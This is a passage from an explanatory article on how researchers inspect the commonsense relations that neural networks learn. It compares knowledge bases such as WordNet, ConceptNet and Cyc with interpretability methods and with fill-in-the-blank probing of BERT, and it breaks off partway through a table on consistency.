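# Inspecting the commonsense relations that neural networks learn

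## Commonsense relations and the knowledge bases that write them down

Commonsense relations are the named links between everyday concepts that almost every adult takes for granted: a robin is a bird, a wing is part of a bird, hot is the opposite of cold. Since the 1980s, several large projects have recorded these links in databases that a person can read line by line. Neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and image recognisers, learn many of the same links from text and pictures, but store them as long lists of numbers that no one can read directly. Inspecting a network's relations means working out which ones it has learned from its answers, its internal numbers, or a comparison with one of the databases.

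### Concepts, relations and triples

A concept is a category, thing, activity or property that people have a word or phrase for, such as bird, wing, fly or hot. A relation is a named link between concepts, such as IsA or PartOf. One statement of a relation is a triple, since it has three parts: the relation and the two concepts that it connects. Baydin and López de Mántaras (2012), in *Evolution of Ideas*, write triples in the form IsA(bird, animal), which reads "a bird is an animal". Six triples in this notation make a small example base:

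- IsA(robin, bird)
- IsA(penguin, bird)
- IsA(bird, animal)
- PartOf(wing, bird)
- CapableOf(bird, fly)
- Antonym(hot, cold)

In a semantic network, each concept is a dot and each triple is a labelled arrow. Philosophers and linguists used such diagrams long before computer scientists did. A triple can be well formed but meaningless, and Baydin and López de Mántaras give Causes(bird, table) as an example. They also separate triples that are true by definition, such as IsA(bird, animal), from triples that merely happen to be true, such as AtLocation(human, city). CapableOf(bird, fly) is of the second kind, because the definition of a bird doesn't require flight.

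### How relations differ in their logic

The six triples imply more than six facts, and how much more depends on the logical properties of each relation.

Antonym is symmetric, so Antonym(hot, cold) implies Antonym(cold, hot). *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993), the founding description of a large electronic dictionary arranged by meaning, points out that "not rich" does not imply "poor", because many people are neither. It also treats antonymy as a link between words, not between meanings. Rise and fall are antonyms, and so are ascend and descend, but most people hesitate to call rise and descend antonyms, although their meanings are just as opposed. So a network that offers "descend" as the opposite of "rise" has found a word with the opposite meaning that is not its antonym.

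IsA is asymmetric, so IsA(robin, bird) rules out IsA(bird, robin). Robin is a hyponym (the more specific term) of bird, and in the reverse relation, bird is a hypernym (the more general term) of robin. Miller and colleagues define x as a hyponym of y if native speakers of English accept a sentence like "An x is a kind of y". PartOf is also asymmetric, with HasA as its reverse.

IsA is also transitive, so IsA(x, y) and IsA(y, z) together imply IsA(x, z). IsA(robin, bird) and IsA(bird, animal) therefore imply IsA(robin, animal), which is not among the six triples. Miller and colleagues call the part-whole relation transitive only "with qualifications". For example, a handle is part of a door and a door is part of a house, but few people would call the handle part of the house. Antonym is symmetric, so it cannot also be transitive. If it were, Antonym(hot, cold) and Antonym(cold, hot) would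 together make hot its own opposite.

Properties also pass down chains of IsA relations, a process computer scientists call inheritance. A wing is part of a bird and a robin is a bird, so a wing is part of a robin, and nobody needs to record that separately for every species. Psychologists have long disputed whether people store knowledge this way. Miller and colleagues recount a 1969 experiment in which Collins and Quillian timed people as they judged sentences. People confirmed "A canary can sing" faster than "A canary can fly", and "A canary has skin" took longest. Collins and Quillian inferred that people store singing with canary, flying with bird and skin with animal, and follow the chain when they need to. But later experimenters found that people confirm "A robin is a bird" faster than "An ostrich is a bird", though each is a single step, and many psychologists gave up the theory.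 Miller and colleagues kept the hierarchy, suggesting that reaction times might reflect how people use the words rather than how far apart the meanings are. Neural networks raise the same problem, since a measurement may not reflect the structure behind it.

Inheritance fails on the fifth triple, because CapableOf(bird, fly) and IsA(penguin, bird) yield CapableOf(penguin, fly), which is false. People use "birds fly" as a default, meaning that birds fly unless there is a reason to think otherwise. This is weaker than "every bird flies", which a single penguin would refute. According to Cycorp's *Technology Overview* (2021), Cyc, a very large knowledge base written in formal logic, contains "Birds fly" along with its exceptions, among them penguins, cassowaries and birds with broken wings. Such defaults are common. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives the rule that one can usually see people's noses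 but not their hearts, which fails during heart surgery.

With defaults, a new premise can also cancel an earlier conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. If we know only that Pip is a bird, we conclude that Pip flies, but we withdraw that conclusion when we learn that Pip is a penguin.

### WordNet, ConceptNet and Cyc

A group of psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began WordNet in 1985. Its basic unit is the synset, a set of words that share one meaning. Two senses of "board", for example, have separate synsets, {board, plank} and {board, committee}. Labelled pointers connect the synsets. The main relation between nouns is IsA, which links canary up to finch, passerine, bird, vertebrate and animal. Such chains seldom exceed a dozen levels. The lexicographers enter only the upward pointers, and a program adds the downward ones. WordNet also has pointers for parts,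 for antonyms and for a few relations between verbs. Miller's *WordNet* (1995) reports that the database then held more than 118,000 word forms, more than 90,000 senses and over 116,000 pointers. Baydin and López de Mántaras report about 117,000 synsets in version 3.

WordNet deliberately leaves out much of what everyone knows about things, such as that trees have bark, grow from seeds and give shade. Miller and colleagues distinguished the meaning of a word from general knowledge about the thing it names, and recorded only the meaning. Among the relations in the example base, WordNet has equivalents for IsA, PartOf and Antonym but not for CapableOf.

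ConceptNet grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that invited volunteers on the web to type in everyday facts. In *ConceptNet 5.5*, Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016) merged those facts with WordNet, the dictionary Wiktionary, a hierarchy of hypernyms from Cyc, and facts collected from players of online games. The resulting graph has over 8 million nodes and over 21 million edges, each of which is a weighted triple. Wiktionary accounts for 18.1 million of the edges, so the graph's size reflects vocabulary in many languages more than common sense. The everyday relations, such as PartOf and UsedFor, come largely from the volunteers and the games.

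Speer and colleagues sort these triples under a core set of 36 relations. They mark seven as symmetric, including Antonym, Synonym and SimilarTo, and the rest as asymmetric, including IsA, PartOf, CapableOf and UsedFor. Unlike WordNet's synsets, ConceptNet's nodes are usually plain words, so "lead" is a single node whether it means the metal or the verb. Text has the same ambiguity, which makes ConceptNet convenient to compare with a network trained on text. Volunteers' contributions also make the data noisy, so Baydin and López de Mántaras, working with an earlier version, discarded every triple whose score in the contributors' votes fell below a minimum.

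Cyc is the oldest of the three and took by far the most labour. Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd started it in 1984 because they believed that a machine needed a large stock of common sense before it could learn from text, and that people would have to write it by hand. The figures given here for its size and labour are the builders' own. Lenat reported about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms in 1995. By 2021 Cycorp, the company that develops and sells Cyc, claimed about 1.5 million concepts and more than 25 million rules and assertions. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, put the labour at 2,000 person-years.

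To decide what to write, Cyc's staff read random pieces of text and asked what the writer had assumed. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", a reader knows that the wet head is the horse's, so the staff recorded that horses have heads and barns do not. They then generalised the first fact as far as it stayed true by default, to "animals have heads". Lenat and Marcus estimate that it would take about a hundred million separate rules to distinguish the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing from one another. Cyc instead uses a single rule, which assumes that two biological groups have no members in common unless one is a kind of the other. Applied to the example base, that rule yields the conclusion that no robin is a penguin, which does not follow from the six triples alone.

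Cyc's language is also richer than triples. "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" links three things, and "people love their children" needs variables:

∀x ∀y (Person(x) ∧ Parent(x, y) → Loves(x, y))

or in words, for any x and y, if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y. Because such rules hold only by default, Cyc collects arguments for and against a conclusion and compares them. All this expressive power makes reasoning slow. Cyc therefore relies on more than a thousand special-purpose reasoners, one of which works out every consequence of each transitive relation in advance and simply looks up the answer. Lenat admits in a footnote that the general theorem prover, kept as a last resort, had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and that the team quietly switched it off.

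### What an ontology adds to a list of triples

Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, adopt a definition of an ontology as a pair (V, A), where V is a vocabulary of concepts and relations, and A is a set of explicit assumptions about them, stated in logic. For the example base, V contains the eight concepts and four relations. A contains the six triples plus any rules we choose to assert, such as Antonym(x, y) → Antonym(y, x), or the default about flight with its exception for penguins.

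On this definition a concept is a condition that a thing either meets or fails, and a class relation is a statement about every thing that meets it:

IsA(robin, bird) means ∀v (Robin(v) → Bird(v))

That is, every robin is a bird. IsA then needs no separate rule to make it transitive, because if all robins are birds and all birds are animals, it follows from the meaning of "all" that all robins are animals.

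Separating V from A matters because two systems can have the same vocabulary but different assumptions. Keser and colleagues imagine two ways of grouping frog, cat, dog and horse. One separates the mammals from the amphibian, and the other sorts the animals by the background in which they usually appear in photographs. Both use the same names but make different assumptions about which animals belong together. By this standard, Cyc is a full ontology, while WordNet and ConceptNet have large vocabularies and few explicit rules. All three contain mistakes and gaps, which makes it harder to use them to evaluate anything else.

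### Layers, representations and next-word prediction

A neural network consists of many small units, called neurons, rather than a list of triples. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier ones. For a given input, the outputs of a layer with n neurons form a list of n numbers, called a vector, which is the input's representation at that layer. Keser and colleagues note that in image networks, early layers tend to encode colours and textures, and later ones shapes and objects.

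Language networks work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a vector for each token at each layer. *Why Do Masked Neural Language Models Still Need Common Sense Knowledge?* (Kwon, Kang and colleagues, 2019) examined the smaller version of BERT, Google's 2018 network. This version has twelve layers and 768 numbers per token. Current models are far larger. At each layer, a token's vector takes in information from the surrounding tokens, so "lead" has different vectors in a sentence about pipes and a sentence about a race.

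The weights start out random, and training sets them. For most chatbots, training begins with next-word prediction. Given a stretch of text, such as "A robin is a kind of", the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training program then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. If "bird" came next and had a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.61; at 0.8 it would be about 0.22. The program adjusts every weight slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over a very large amount of text. BERT is trained on two other tasks together. In one, the program hides random words in a passage and the network predicts them from the words on both sides. In the other, the network predicts whether the second of two sentences followed the first in the original text. BERT's training text was 3.3 billion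 words from Wikipedia and a collection of books.

Neither procedure involves relations explicitly. Learning IsA(robin, bird) lowers the penalty only to the extent that it improves these guesses, and anything that improves them equally, such as the fact that "robin" and "bird" appear together, would work as well. The training text is also a concern, since Lenat observed that the most basic assertions, such as "You have to be awake to eat", hardly ever appear in print because stating them would confuse or insult the reader. But text is full of indirect traces of these assertions. For example, many stories have people waking up before breakfast, which suggests that people do not eat while asleep. Finding out how much a network learns from such traces requires examining the network.

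### Pictures and captions in one space

Some networks learn from images and text together. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has two parts, one that turns a picture into a vector and one that turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Training uses pictures paired with their captions. As Keser and colleagues describe this kind of training, a picture and its description must end up with the same or similar vectors. That demand alone would be too easy to meet, since a network could give every input the same vector, so CLIP's training also pushes each picture away from the captions of other pictures. The measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

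cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

A photograph of a robin and the phrase "a photo of a robin" should therefore have nearby vectors in a shared space. This lets researchers find a vector for a concept by typing its name. Keser and colleagues suggest that the pictures might bring a network's concepts closer to human ones than text alone could, but they warn that training does not guarantee good alignment between pictures and text. Here too, CLIP is trained only to match pictures with captions, and no one tells it that a robin is a kind of bird.

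A network trained in any of these ways could have learned very different amounts of the example base. It might place robin near bird without encoding which term is more general. It might complete both "A robin is a kind of" and "A bird is a kind of" correctly but fail to combine the two facts. It might apply the rule that birds fly even to penguins, or it might have learned about each species separately and have no general rule about birds. Relations in WordNet or ConceptNet can be looked up, but a network has no entries to look up, so finding out which relations it has learned requires another method.

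## Why a network's weights do not show its relations

The most direct method would be to print out the weights and read the relations off them. This worked for one early network, for reasons that help explain why it fails for today's networks.

### Hinton's family trees

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) describes two family trees of twelve people each, one English and one Italian. The trees had the same shape, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. Hinton wrote the trees out as 104 triples, such as HasAunt(Colin, Margaret), using twelve relations that included father, wife, aunt and nephew. He then trained a small network to produce the second person in a triple when given the first person and the relation.

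The input layer had 24 neurons for the first person and 12 for the relation, and each triple switched on one neuron in each group. The person neurons fed a group of six neurons, and the relation neurons fed another six. These twelve fed a central layer of twelve, followed by a layer of six and finally 24 output neurons, one for each possible answer. The network therefore had at most 576 connections. After Hinton's program had gone through 100 of the triples 1,500 times, the network answered all 100 correctly.

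Each person switched on a single input neuron, so the weights from that neuron to the group of six determined the person's representation, and one diagram of these weights could show all 24 people. Three of the six neurons had clear meanings. One separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate value for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. No triple mentions these features, but the network learned to encode them because they made the answers easier to predict. Most of the other neurons did not depend on nationality, so counterparts in the two trees had similar representations, and what the network learned about one family carried over to the other.

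Hinton also tested the network on the four triples he had held back from training. He did two runs, starting from different random weights, and the network got all four right in the first and three in the second. Eight trials is a small sample, but the network could not have got these answers by memorising pairs of names, because the first person in each of these triples had never appeared with the right answer in training.

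Much of this readability came from the design. Hinton knew what the trees contained, so he knew what to look for. To make the weights easier to interpret, he also used weight decay, shrinking every weight by 0.2% after each training step so that only weights that helped the predictions stayed large. By contrast, *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) examined a version of the language network Llama 3.1 that has eight billion weights and computes 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. Nobody could know the contents of its training text as fully as Hinton knew his family trees.

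### More concepts than neurons

The easiest network to read would have one neuron for each concept. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation and point out that the structure of such a network mirrors the structure of its knowledge. The family-tree network did not use local representations in its hidden layers. It represented Colin as a pattern over six neurons, though several of them still had a meaning that a person could name.

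In large language networks such neurons seem to be rare. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they become active for several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains this with the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as "mentions a bird", and the network represents each one as a direction in the space of its vectors.

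"Toy Models of Superposition" tested the idea by training very small networks to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

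The geometry of the pentagon shows why this works and when it fails. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have a cosine of 0.31, while the others are 144° apart and have a cosine of −0.81. If one feature is present with strength 1, reading the vector along the other four directions gives 0.31 twice and −0.81 twice, although those features are absent. The toy network sets negative values to zero, and subtracting a small constant would remove the 0.31 as well. But if two features that are not neighbours are both present with strength 1, their sum points along the direction between them. Reading the vector along that direction gives 0.62 for an absent feature, while the two present features get only 0.19 each. Superposition therefore depends on features seldom occurring together.

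Superposition also makes single neurons hard to interpret. If one corner of the pentagon lies along the first axis, the first of the two numbers takes the values 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 for the five features, so it responds to all of them. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes rare features as the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions of their own. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far their results from toy models apply to real networks.

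### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, a second network might be able to find them. A sparse autoencoder takes a representation x of n numbers and computes a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero. It then tries to rebuild x from that list:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each dⱼ is a direction that the autoencoder has learned, and zⱼ is the strength of that feature in x. In the standard version, training lowers the sum of two terms:

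|x − x̂|² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilding, the second penalises the use of many features at once, and the number λ sets the balance. Researchers then look at the texts that make a given zⱼ large and give that feature a name. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, recount that early work found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, and that later teams applied the method to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

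Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so Korznikov and colleagues first tested autoencoders on artificial data whose features they had chosen themselves. They created 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each representation by adding about 20 of them together. Some features were common and others very rare, as in real networks. Four leading types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data, which would normally be considered reasonable. However, three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the features they found were the most frequent ones. If rare features are also the ones that networks put into superposition, autoencoders are least able to recover the features for which they are most needed.

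They then turned to Gemma 2, a Google language network, and compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed an important part at random values or kept it close to them. The handicapped versions scored nearly as well:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the representation | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a property from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
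| Changing one fact by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The comparison shows that a good score on these tests is poor evidence that the features belong to the network. Autoencoders may still learn something, because training adjusted the remaining parts of these versions.

Korznikov and colleagues also list problems that other groups reported in 2025. The features depend heavily on the random starting values, and they often do worse than other methods in practical tasks. Another problem, feature absorption, matters especially for IsA. A general feature fails to activate because a more specific one activates in its place, so a "bird" feature might not respond to robins. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee that its features are reproducible. Even a perfect dictionary of features would list concepts such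 as robin and bird but not the relation between them.

### Different coordinates, same answers

One could give up on single neurons and compare whole vectors instead, on the assumption that related concepts lie close together. But a network's behaviour does not fix how close they are. In the last step of a language network, the score of each possible next token is the product of two vectors, a vector u for the text so far and an output vector v for the token:

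score = u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ

The network then turns the scores into probabilities. Now multiply the first number of every u by 3 and divide the first number of every v by 3. Since (3u₁)(v₁/3) = u₁v₁, every score stays the same, and so does every answer that the network could ever give. The angles between the vectors do change. Suppose that a network has the vector (1, 1) for "hot" and (1, −1) for "cold", and that some output token has the vector (0.6, 0.2):

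| First axis multiplied by | hot | cold | Output vector | Score after hot | Score after cold | Cosine of hot and cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1/3 | (1/3, 1) | (1/3, −1) | (1.8, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.8 |

All three rows describe the same behaviour, but judging by the cosines, hot and cold would look unrelated in the first row, near-synonyms in the second and opposites in the third.

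Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, worked this out for simple recommender systems, which learn a vector for each user and each item and predict a user's taste from the product of the two. In one case they could choose the stretch so that every item had a cosine of 0 with every other item, without changing the predictions. In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, the pattern of cosines varied greatly with the stretch, even among reasonable choices.

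How much freedom remains depends on the training. Training programs usually add a penalty, called regularisation, that keeps the numbers small. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two vectors, as in the case just described, every stretch gets the same penalty. If it applies to each side separately, as weight decay does, the freedom to stretch disappears. Let H be the sum of the squared first numbers on the word side and W the same sum on the output side. Stretching the first axis by d changes the penalty on that axis to d²H + W/d², which is smallest only when d⁴ = W/H. Only rotations remain free, and they do not change cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the cosines that this penalty selects match similarity of meaning. They also expect deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, because different layers may have different penalties.

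Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the derivation but blames the training, not the cosine. If training forces every vector to have length 1, as CLIP's does for picture and caption vectors, it rules out a stretch, which would change most of their lengths. Shortening the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because (3, 1) and (3, −1) still have a cosine of 0.8.

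The example of hot and cold shows a gap in the proof. At length 1, their vectors are about (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.34 and the second by 0.45 gives (0.95, 0.32) and (0.95, −0.32). Both vectors still have length 1, but their cosine has risen from 0 to 0.8. A third vector along either axis would rule out this scaling, because its length would change. The proof therefore needs many vectors pointing in varied directions, which a large vocabulary should provide.

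In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) measured this effect in small trained image networks. He stretched the representations in the last hidden layer and adjusted the following weights to keep every prediction the same. When the strongest stretch was 20 times the weakest, about 37% of the images had a different nearest neighbour. Cain chose these stretches himself, so the experiment shows how much closeness can change, but not how much ordinary training distorts it. He notes that the normalisation steps in larger language networks may restrict the freedom to make such changes. One remedy is to rescale the data so that it varies equally in every direction, which makes the cosines unique, though not necessarily meaningful.

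Some properties survive every such change. If the step from robin to bird equals the step from salmon to fish, the two steps stay equal under any linear map. A linear map that carries hyponyms to their hypernyms also has a counterpart in the new coordinates, which is one attraction of linear relational embedding, a method that looks for such maps. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews a theorem that two networks' representations differ only by an invertible linear map if the networks give exactly the same probabilities and their vectors span the whole space. *All or None* (2024) extends this to language networks that do not span the space or that use vectors of different lengths, under a looser definition of equivalence.

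Two separately trained networks never agree exactly, however, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that near agreement guarantees much less. In their construction, both networks become almost certain of the right answer as the output vectors grow longer. The arrangement of the other answers then hardly affects the probabilities, so the two networks can arrange them in ways that no linear map connects. The same thing happened with image networks that performed similarly well. In experiments on artificial data, though, wider networks had more similar representations, so large networks' representations may be more alike than the theorem guarantees.

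### Stored and computed relations

The coordinates can hide a relation that a network stores, but a network can also give the right answer without storing the triple anywhere as a separate object. Suppose it encodes the size of each of 1,000 animals. When a text names two of them, the network could compare their sizes to tell which is larger, and so answer 499,500 different questions. A search for the triple LargerThan(goose, robin) would find nothing, although the network would answer that question correctly every time.

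A relation is stored, in this sense, if the network's representation of a concept already encodes it before the text mentions the relation or the other concept. It is computed if the network works it out only when processing the concept together with either of these. Cyc also works out many facts on demand, but from written rules that a person can read.

In 1986, Hinton described how a network can compute relations through steps he called micro-inferences. His example was a neuron that becomes active when the first person is old and the relation links people of the same age. That neuron makes an old person the expected answer. It helps with HasHusband for any old woman, so it contributes to many triples. The network had only 12 central neurons for 100 training triples, so it could not have used a separate one for each triple. Changing the weights to correct one fact about Colin would therefore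 also change the network's answers about people with similar representations.

Language networks can do some of each. Valer and colleagues tested how much of an answer is already present before a network sees the question. They gave a network a sentence together with a question about it, such as whether it is in the past, present or future tense, and recorded the probability it gave each possible answer. They then gave it the sentence alone and trained a linear probe to predict those probabilities from the network's representation of the sentence. For tense, the probe's predictions were very close for Llama 3.1 and less close for the smaller Gemma 2, with average KL divergences of about 0.02 and 0.23. KL divergence measures the gap between two sets of probabilities and is 0 when they match. Results for truthfulness were also strong, while those for the language of a sentence and for subjectivity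 were weaker or depended on the network.

The probe predicts what the network would answer, true or not. Llama was poor at recognising subjective statements, but the probe could still partly recover its wrong answers from the model's middle layers. The questions concern whole sentences, so the results are only indirect evidence about triples such as IsA(robin, bird). A successful probe shows that the answer was available in advance, but the network may still compute it afresh when asked. If the probe fails, the answer might be absent or in a form that no linear probe can read.

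### Properties that predict equally well

Even a property that is easy to read from a network may not be the one a researcher is looking for, because training rewards only correct predictions. In the family-tree network, none of the six person neurons encoded the first person's sex. Hinton traced this to his choice of relations. Each of the twelve relations already determined the sex of the answer (an aunt is always female and a nephew always male), so the first person's sex added no useful information. One of the six relation neurons specialised in the sex of the answer. Hinton thought that a relation such as spouse would have made the network encode the first person's sex too, because the answer would then have depended on it.

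A network can also encode a substitute for the intended relation. Cats and dogs are both mammals, and people tend to photograph both indoors. If a set of pictures contains no other animals, a network that groups cats and dogs by background makes the same predictions as one that groups them by biology, so training penalizes both networks equally. The hierarchy by background that Keser and colleagues imagine fails for horses, which are mammals that people usually photograph outdoors.

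Adding a few such cases to the training data may not help much. Suppose a network uses the background and gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 in 99 pictures out of 100, but only 0.1 in the other. With the penalty −log p, its average penalty is about 0.127. A network that used the biology and gave the right answer a probability of 0.9 every time would average 0.105. That is only slightly lower, so if the background is easier to detect, the network may learn to use the background first.

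Hinton deliberately prevented such shortcuts. He represented each person to his network as a single active neuron, with nothing to suggest age, sex or appearance, so the network could predict well only by working out the structure of the families. Photographs and ordinary text are full of the clues he removed. A correct answer about cats and dogs is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned what a mammal is, unless the network also answers correctly about the horse.

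## Asking the network in words

A researcher can also ask a network directly whether a robin is a bird. This avoids the problem of coordinates, because the answer does not depend on how the network arranges its vectors. However, the wording of the question, the list of permitted answers and what people tend to write all affect the answer.

### Filling in the blank

BERT learned by guessing hidden words, so researchers can question it in the same format. For CapableOf(bird, fly), the steps are:

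1. Turn the triple into a sentence, "Birds can fly."
2. Hide the last word, leaving "Birds can ___."
3. Have the network compute a probability for every word that could fill the blank, and rank the words.
4. Find the place of "fly" in the ranking.

After doing this for many triples, the researcher reports how often the expected word came first, or among the first ten.

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, built LAMA, the first widely used test of this kind. It included 11,458 ConceptNet triples covering 16 relations, worded using sentences that the Open Mind Common Sense volunteers had typed in. They compared six networks on a shared vocabulary of about 21,000 tokens. BERT-large ranked the expected word first in 19.2% of cases, and the smaller version of BERT did so in 15.6%. The other four networks scored between 3.6% and 6.2%. Always guessing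 the most common answers for each relation would have scored 4.8%.

Some of BERT's other answers were reasonable. For "A pond is for ___", its first guess was "swimming", and the expected answer, "fish", came fourth. LAMA's scoring skips other answers that its data mark as correct, but the data don't include every true answer. Petroni and colleagues found that rewording a question could raise or lower the score, so they regarded their results as a lower bound on what a network has learned. They also warned that BERT might get answers right only because the question's subject and the answer often appear together in text.

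### SenseLAMA and the number of candidates

LAMA accepts only single tokens as answers, and it cannot separate the senses of a word. Loureiro and Jorge (2022), in *Probing Commonsense Knowledge in Pre-trained Language Models*, extended BERT-large's vocabulary with about 117,000 WordNet synsets. They built a vector for each sense, mostly by averaging BERT's vectors for words annotated with that sense and for the words in its definition. They then used a linear map to fit these vectors to BERT's vocabulary. The extended network completes "A mouse is a kind of" with "rat" for the animal sense of "mouse" and "computer keyboard" for the device sense.

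Their test, SenseLAMA, takes triples from WordNet, ConceptNet and Wikidata, a large public database of facts. It has a short version, limited to the most frequent senses, and a full version:

| | Short version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | 4,960 | 117,659 |
| Questions | 2,925 | 52,000 |
| Expected answer first | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| Expected answer in first 10 | 59.1% | 23.1% |
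| Expected answer in first 100 | 83.2% | 45.8% |

BERT's score dropped in the full version because the test changed, not because BERT had learned less. The longer list of candidates has more wrong answers that can outrank the expected one, and many of them are close in meaning to it. The questions also changed, since 94% of those in the full version are absent from the short one, and many concern rare concepts. The two percentages therefore cannot show how much of the drop comes from the longer list. Compared with random guessing, BERT looks better on the full version, where 7.2% is about 8,400 times the chance rate, than on the short version, where 24.4% is about 1,200 times. A first-guess score means little without the list of candidates, and it does not measure the share of relations that a network has learned.

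Scores also differ between relations. In the short version, BERT's first guess was right for 38% of the WordNet antonyms. Among ConceptNet's relations, it was right for 36% of the PartOf questions and 28% of the IsA questions, but only 8% for CapableOf and 4% for HasProperty. The last two relations have fewer than 50 questions each, and they allow many true answers. For example, a bird can fly, sing, swim or lay eggs, but only one of these answers counts as correct.

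Two further comparisons make the scores harder to interpret. Loureiro and Jorge put the subject's WordNet definition before each question, and the definition of the animal mouse begins "any of numerous small rodents", which nearly answers an IsA question. Without the definitions, the first-guess score in the short version fell to 16.9%. They also tried ignoring the relation and picking the concept whose vector is nearest to the subject's, which scored 17.2%. This method did better than the worded questions on WordNet's relations (26.1% against 21.2%) but worse on ConceptNet's (3.1% against 10.2%). The relation's wording therefore clearly helped with ConceptNet's relations, but closeness between concepts alone could account for much of the success with WordNet's.

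### Answers that ignore part of the question

A network can score well on a relation by favouring a few likely answers. Kwon and colleagues tested BERT on 37 ConceptNet relations, and MadeOf gave some of the best results, with the expected word among the top ten predictions in more than half the cases. But "wood" ranked high for most subjects, and "metal" and "glass" were in the top ten for more than 70% of them. BERT had learned which materials things are usually made of, but its answers depended comparatively little on the object in the question, which works for tables but not for butter.

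BERT also confused opposite relations, though the words it predicted were on the right theme. When Kwon and colleagues prompted BERT-large for a synonym and then an antonym of the same word, its top prediction was the same 58% of the time. When they prompted it for a synonym, its top ten predictions included one of the word's antonyms in 40% of cases.

Negation caused similar trouble. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted "not" or "cannot" into LAMA's questions. BERT-large gave "fly" a probability of about 0.6 after "Birds can" and about 0.7 after "Birds cannot". Its first guess stayed the same for 31% of the ConceptNet questions. The ranking of all the candidates hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.89 between the plain and negated versions, where 1 would mean the same order. In most of the data, changing the subject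 of a plain question, such as asking for Newton's birthplace instead of Einstein's, altered the ranking more than adding "not" did.

The fill-in-the-blank format is partly responsible for these results. BERT has to supply a word even when it has no good answer, and Kassner and Schütze found no probability threshold that would separate valid answers from invalid ones. People also write the words "birds cannot fly", for instance about penguins, so a network that learned to predict text is not necessarily wrong to predict them.

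To see whether BERT could learn negation, researchers trained a new copy on artificial sentences about 200 subjects and ten pairs of opposite adjectives. If a subject was good, the sentences "x is good" and "x is not bad" were both true. The network filled the blank correctly for about 90% of the sentences it had seen but only 20% of the new ones. After extra training in labelling sentences true or false, it labelled every new sentence correctly. So the network could learn the distinction, but it had not done so by training to fill in missing words.

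Adding a single word that a person would ignore could also change BERT's answer. Kassner and Schütze took 146 ConceptNet questions that BERT-large had answered correctly and put a wrong answer in front of each, as in "Talk? Birds can ___." BERT then got only 17% of the questions right when the added word was one it had already given a high probability, and 48% when the word was a wrong answer chosen at random.

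### The same question in different words

In ConceptNet, a triple has one entry however a user phrases the request. To measure how far BERT falls short of this, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues wrote 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations (*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, 2021). For example, "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on" should get the same answer. A relation with n patterns has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare, and consistency is the percentage of pairs that get the same answer, right or wrong.

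The relations were encyclopedic, such as a person's birthplace, so the figures do not measure common sense. To make the task easier, Elazar and colleagues let the networks choose only among the correct answers to other questions about the same relation. Even so, BERT-large was consistent for only 61% of the pairs. Its accuracy depended on how strictly they counted:

| A fact counts as known if BERT-large gets it right with | Share of facts |
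|---|---|
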